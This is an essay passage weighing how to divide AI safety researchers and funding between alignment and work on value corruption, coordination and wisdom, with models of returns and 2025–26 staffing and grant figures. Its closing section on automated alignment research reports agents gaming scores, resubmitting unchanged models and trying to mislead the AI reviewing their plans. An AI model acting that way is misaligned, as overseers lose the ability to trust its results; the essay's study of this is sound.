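So he argued from Christiano's estimates instead. He counted about 20 people working full-time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody working on value corruption. He suggested as a rule of thumb that the number of people working on a risk should be proportional to its size. By that rule, value corruption should have at least two people even if it were a tenth as big a risk as AI motivation. Christiano thought the rule was roughly right, although he expected a more tractable problem to deserve 2 to 10 times as many people per unit of risk. In this case he was happy with about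 ten people on motivation for each person on value corruption.

Dai thought Christiano should accept a ratio of ten to one, but by the same rule, Dai's own estimates call for equal numbers of people on the two problems. Dai also wanted to consider how a new researcher affects the future growth of a field and the views of policymakers, but he did not know how to quantify either effect.

Some research could serve both purposes. Christiano thought that if AI was likely to be bad at philosophy, one of the best responses was to make it relatively better at philosophy. He thought "factored cognition", which breaks hard questions into small steps that people can check, might do this, and he was already interested in it for alignment. Dai agreed but expected some factored cognition projects to help more with motivation and others more with value corruption.

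### When ten to one follows

Dai's rule is correct if research has logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the effort on a problem does the same amount of good. Suppose *a* people work on alignment and *b* on value corruption, and the total good they do is 10 ln *a* + ln *b*, so that a doubling does ten times as much good in alignment as in value corruption. A little extra work then does good at a rate of 10/*a* in alignment and 1/*b* in value corruption. The best division makes these rates equal, so *a* should be ten times *b*. With 22 people, 20 would work on alignment and 2 on value corruption.

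| People on alignment | People on value corruption | Good from a little more alignment work | Good from a little more work on value corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If 20 people work on the larger problem for every one on the smaller, and doubling the effort on the smaller problem is worth only a tenth as much as doubling it on the larger, the next person still does about twice as much good on the smaller problem. Christiano acknowledged that someone could consistently think one problem deserved ten times as many people and still think the next person should work on the other.

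Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns in a field with many separate problems. Suppose about as many problems take 10 to 100 days to solve as take 100 to 1,000 days, and the harder problems are no more valuable. If people solve the easiest ones first, each group takes about ten times as much work as the one before and does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt also argues that the expected benefit of work on a single problem often grows logarithmically when nobody knows how hard it is.

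The pattern is only approximate. In one of his examples, a field contains 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of work, an extra unit does about a quarter as much good as it did after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. If returns in both fields declined at this slower rate, effort should be divided about 14 to 1 between fields with weights of 10 and 1.

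Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field, and Dai placed work on value corruption at that stage. If nobody is working on a problem, the formula makes the first hour of work infinitely valuable, which is absurd. The formula also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Solving metaphilosophy might be such a discovery, in which case progress would come in one large jump or not at all.

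A ten-to-one split of effort follows only if "10 times" describes the value of doubling the effort in each field. After accepting the ratio, Christiano told Dai that the figure had originally been an estimate of cost-effectiveness, not of the total value at risk. Cost-effectiveness usually means how much good a little more work would do, given how many people already work on the problem. If cost-effectiveness is ten times higher for alignment, the next person should work on alignment, however few people work on the other problem.

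With logarithmic returns, this reading leads to a much more lopsided division. Suppose 20 people work on alignment and one works on value corruption, and an extra researcher does ten times as much good on alignment as on value corruption. Alignment's weight must then be 200 times that of value corruption, so alignment should receive every new researcher until it has 200.

Such weights are more extreme than Christiano's other remarks imply. At the far end of his range, value corruption is ten times smaller as a danger than misalignment and ten times less tractable, which gives weights of only 100 and 1. With effort split 20 to 1, extra work on alignment would then do five times as much good as extra work on value corruption, not ten times. He later put misalignment at perhaps half of the total risk, so he did not think that all other risks combined were ten times smaller. Christiano offered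 all these figures as rough guesses. Ten to one seemed about right to him, but it doesn't follow from a calculation that both men accepted.

### Where people and money went in 2025 and 2026

Dai's figure of 20 people is long out of date. By one count in September 2025, AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time people on technical work, up from an estimated 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 100.

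This weakens the case for moving people from alignment to coordination in general, because coordination, broadly defined, already has nearly as many people as technical safety. But many of those 500 people write regulations, enforce them or campaign for them, and few study how rivals could make an agreement that both would keep. On the technical side, only two of the 70 groups counted, with 11 people in total, were listed as working on "multi-agent alignment".

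The count has no category for wisdom. The nearest groups are Forethought (8 people), a group working on "value learning" (3), and a group studying the risk that society locks in bad arrangements (2). If ten to one were still the right ratio and all 600 technical staff worked on alignment, about 60 people should be working on value corruption. The three groups have 13 people in total, and not all of their work is on that problem.

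The true number is probably higher than 13. The count omits the Cooperative AI Foundation, many Chinese groups, and academics who study these questions without calling their work AI safety, including some who run experiments on flattery and persuasion. But the count also includes people who do other work. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 staff, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of powerful AI.

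Funding has grown faster than staff. In 2024, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and helping organisations get started. Manifund (2026), a charitable funding platform, reports that the figure more than doubled to $351 million in 2025.

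Grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund have also become larger, rising from an average of about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the part of 2026 that Manifund covered. Manifund counted 189 grants worth $324.3 million in the first period and 75 worth $240.6 million in the second. These figures leave out some of the largest awards, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control even if it is misaligned.

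Other funders are expanding too. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 total, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). The running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

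These totals don't separate intent alignment from the rest of AI safety, so we can't tell from them what share goes to coordination or wisdom. But they are large enough that funders could afford a much larger effort on value corruption. Sixty researchers at $300,000 a year each would cost $18 million a year, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Funders could pay for them out of growth in funding, without taking anyone away from alignment.

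Finding suitable people would be harder. Technical research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while governance fellowships produced perhaps several hundred a year. Organisations had a greater shortage of senior researchers to supervise junior technical applicants than of the applicants themselves. Alignment therefore loses much less when a junior researcher chooses another field than when a senior one does. But research on wisdom has even fewer senior people to supervise newcomers, so the first useful step may be for a few experienced researchers to move there and start groups. Only about 30 to 60 people in the world assessed AI safety grants for a living, which limited how many unfamiliar projects they could examine.

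### Whether people must solve both problems

Researchers also disagree about whether a good outcome depends on both kinds of work. Suppose the chance of solving alignment is 0.8, the chance of having enough coordination and wisdom is 0.3, and the two are independent. A research programme can raise either chance by 0.05.

If a good outcome requires both, its probability is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If either is enough, its probability is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86, because a bad outcome requires both to fail.

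| | Starting chance of a good outcome | Gain from adding 0.05 to alignment | Gain from adding 0.05 to coordination and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.24 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| Either is enough | 0.86 | 0.035 | 0.010 |

If both are needed, the programme should work on the weaker condition, coordination and wisdom, because progress there helps in the 80% of cases where researchers solve alignment. Progress on alignment helps only in the 30% of cases where people also have the coordination and wisdom to use it well. If either is enough, the programme should work on the stronger condition, alignment, because progress there helps in the 70% of cases where coordination and wisdom fail. Progress on coordination and wisdom helps only in the 20% of cases where alignment fails.

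Someone who is unsure which case applies can average the gains across the two cases. If there is a 50% chance that both kinds of work are needed, each option gains 0.025 on average. The break-even point is 50% whatever the starting chances are, provided that the same effort produces the same improvement on each side. If it produces less on one side, the answer can change. If both are needed, work on coordination and wisdom remains the better choice until a given improvement there takes more than about 2.7 times as much effort as the same improvement in alignment.

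Dai's view is close to saying that both kinds of work are needed, because he thinks a good long-term future requires correct answers to philosophical questions as well as AI with good motives. Critch's view is harder to classify, because he wanted skill at both alignment and cooperation but accepted that success at either might prevent the production web. Both could still be necessary for the whole future to go well.

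LessWrong commenter Max H argued more generally that solving either the coordination problem or the technical problem would be enough. He thought that governments able to stop everyone from building human-level AI for as long as necessary could probably solve most other coordination problems too. He also thought that if the technical problem were completely solved, the people in control would mostly be researchers at large AI companies. He trusted most of them to direct AI towards what humanity would collectively want if it knew more and thought for longer.

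Others doubted that researchers would make the decision. One compared them to the physicists who built the hydrogen bomb and then had little say over its use. Another thought it was quite a gamble to rely on a lead researcher to turn down nearly unlimited power. A third expected the researcher to take the power and use it well, arguing that pursuing power is what corrupts people and that someone who already has it is free to be kind.

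Max H's argument about a technical solution depends on who controls the AI. If that person is wise and generous, part of the second condition is already met, and if not, the technical solution is not enough. So for intent alignment, his case is closer to "both are needed" than it first appears. His argument about governments fits "either is enough" better, since people who never build powerful AI do not need to align it. But preventing everyone from building it would require a far stronger agreement than any that governments have accepted.

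Max H thought that people were on course to solve neither problem and should work on both. One reply expected only imperfect solutions to each: a badly organised international agreement, and AI just aligned enough to keep rogue systems in check for a while. In that situation, a serious failure on either problem could be fatal, even if a perfect solution to one would have made solving the other unnecessary.

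### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) extends the argument that both kinds of work are needed into a more general model. It estimates the value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, for "surviving", is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the value of its future. *F*, for "flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, measured against the best futures people could realistically achieve.

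With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, raising *F* by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising *S* by one point. The difference is larger if each problem is solved completely. Raising *S* to 100% would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best achievable value, while raising *F* to 100% would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the estimates of *S* and *F*. If *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%, solving flourishing adds only 1.9 times as much as solving survival, but if *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%, it adds 9,801 times as much. Someone who thinks an ordinary pleasant future would achieve most of the possible value would set *F* high and see little reason to change priorities. Forethought also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected, partly because most people don't want to die and will probably spend more on survival as they understand the risks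 better.

The model also discounts the value of work on survival because catastrophe is more likely in worlds with worse prospects. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, while the risk of catastrophe is 2% and 38% respectively. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they were in the badly run world, so the future they saved has an expected value of 1.9%, rather than the 10% average across both worlds. Work on survival is then about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed.

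The case for pairing alignment research with work on coordination and wisdom is weaker if the danger comes mainly from the technical difficulty of alignment. Even a competent, careful society could then need alignment research to save it, and it might achieve a great deal with the future it gained. But if the danger comes mainly from developers racing each other, successful alignment research may often save a world whose leaders still can't cooperate.

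*S* does not correspond exactly to alignment, nor *F* to coordination and wisdom. An agreement that prevents a reckless race improves survival, so the model could support coordination even if flourishing had no special priority. Some work on flourishing is also technical work on AI. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests making advanced AI "loaded with good, reflective values" as well as corrigible. He also suggests reducing the risk that a few people gain control and improving the decisions that shape the world after powerful AI arrives.

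MacAskill concludes that work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival. He isn't confident that it is more important, because progress on flourishing may be harder. With logarithmic returns, the difference in tractability would have to be large to outweigh a 36-fold difference in scale and a 10-fold difference in neglect, which multiply to 360. Forethought argues that problems people can work on at all usually differ in tractability by no more than about 100 times. That is less than 360, but a higher value for *F* could easily reverse the comparison.

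### Following one's interests

In 2021, when comparing the disaster stories by Critch and Christiano, Shah thought that any particular person's choice between intent alignment and coordination mattered less than which of the two interested that person more. He guessed that, all else equal, one more technical researcher would do more good working on intent alignment than on coordination.

Personal interest could decide which topic a researcher should choose. In the numerical example, choosing the better topic increased the gain by a factor of 2.7 when both topics were needed and 3.5 when either was enough. Someone who would get four times as much done on the topic they cared about should therefore choose it in either case. A gifted programmer with no patience for moral philosophy would probably waste a year on metaphilosophy, as would many philosophers who spent a year training language models.

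Shah's preference for alignment covered only technical research, so it does not apply to lawyers, diplomats or most philosophers. It was also about the situation in 2021, and a preference about where to add the next researcher should change as the fields grow.

His advice is less useful to funders and universities, because people become interested in subjects that they have heard about and that offer teachers, colleagues and jobs. If nearly all the fellowships train people for technical safety work, few students will find out whether they would have been good at designing treaties or studying how values change. Individuals can follow their interests while funders offer more ways into the smaller fields. Dai similarly asked Christiano only to avoid discouraging others from looking at value corruption, not to change subject himself.

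### Automated alignment research

AI may soon change how much alignment work people have to do themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train faults out of language models. They chose ten faults with public tests, including deception, sycophancy and answering harmful requests when tricked.

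For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After another AI approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents could build on each other's results. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

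The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Scores for all ten faults also improved on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The smallest improvement was for sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but sycophancy is also the fault closest to Dai's concerns about judgement.

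Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to develop a method. On all seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents beat the researchers' best idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which may have been lucky. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power used for training, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

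In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The trial measured only those faults, so it doesn't show that AI could replace the rest of that training.

If AI can do such work cheaply, people may be more useful elsewhere. In the example with logarithmic returns, the best division was 20 people on alignment and 2 on value corruption. If agents add as much alignment work as 180 people, the next person would do ten times as much good on value corruption as on alignment. This assumes that agents can do every kind of alignment research equally well, but the evidence so far is about faults that a program can score.

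*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why research without such scores is more dangerous to automate. AI agents under pressure to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. These mistakes may not look like human ones, and some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for people to assess. Agents built from the same model may also share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. People could then combine many flawed results into a confident judgement that a system is safe.

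Even measurable work needs people. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plan. Case studies from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describe runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also raised scores in ways that did not serve the purpose of the task.

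Anthropic expects the main limit on alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measurements. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. Automation would then reduce the need for people who invent fixes for known faults and increase the need for people who can discover new faults and tell whether a fix really works. Anthropic's decision in November to move dozens of engineers into alignment, security and monitoring suggests that it did not yet have researchers to spare. Easy fixes for visible faults could also lead to earlier deployment, as Dai fears.

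Some research on coordination could be automated. Experiments with contracts and mediators already produce a score, so AI agents could search for rules that make cooperation more reliable. People could then check whether real governments or companies would accept those rules. Research on wisdom has few such scores, and an agent told to make users more satisfied with their values might learn to flatter them.

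People who design measurements for alignment may be the most useful recruits for research on wisdom. They know how a model can score well on a test while missing its purpose, and the same problem arises in a year-long trial of how AI assistants change people's values. If they could build a test of good judgement on which flattery didn't raise the score, AI agents could do much of the remaining work. Until someone does, research on wisdom will depend on human researchers more than most alignment work does, and agents will widen the gap between the two fields.
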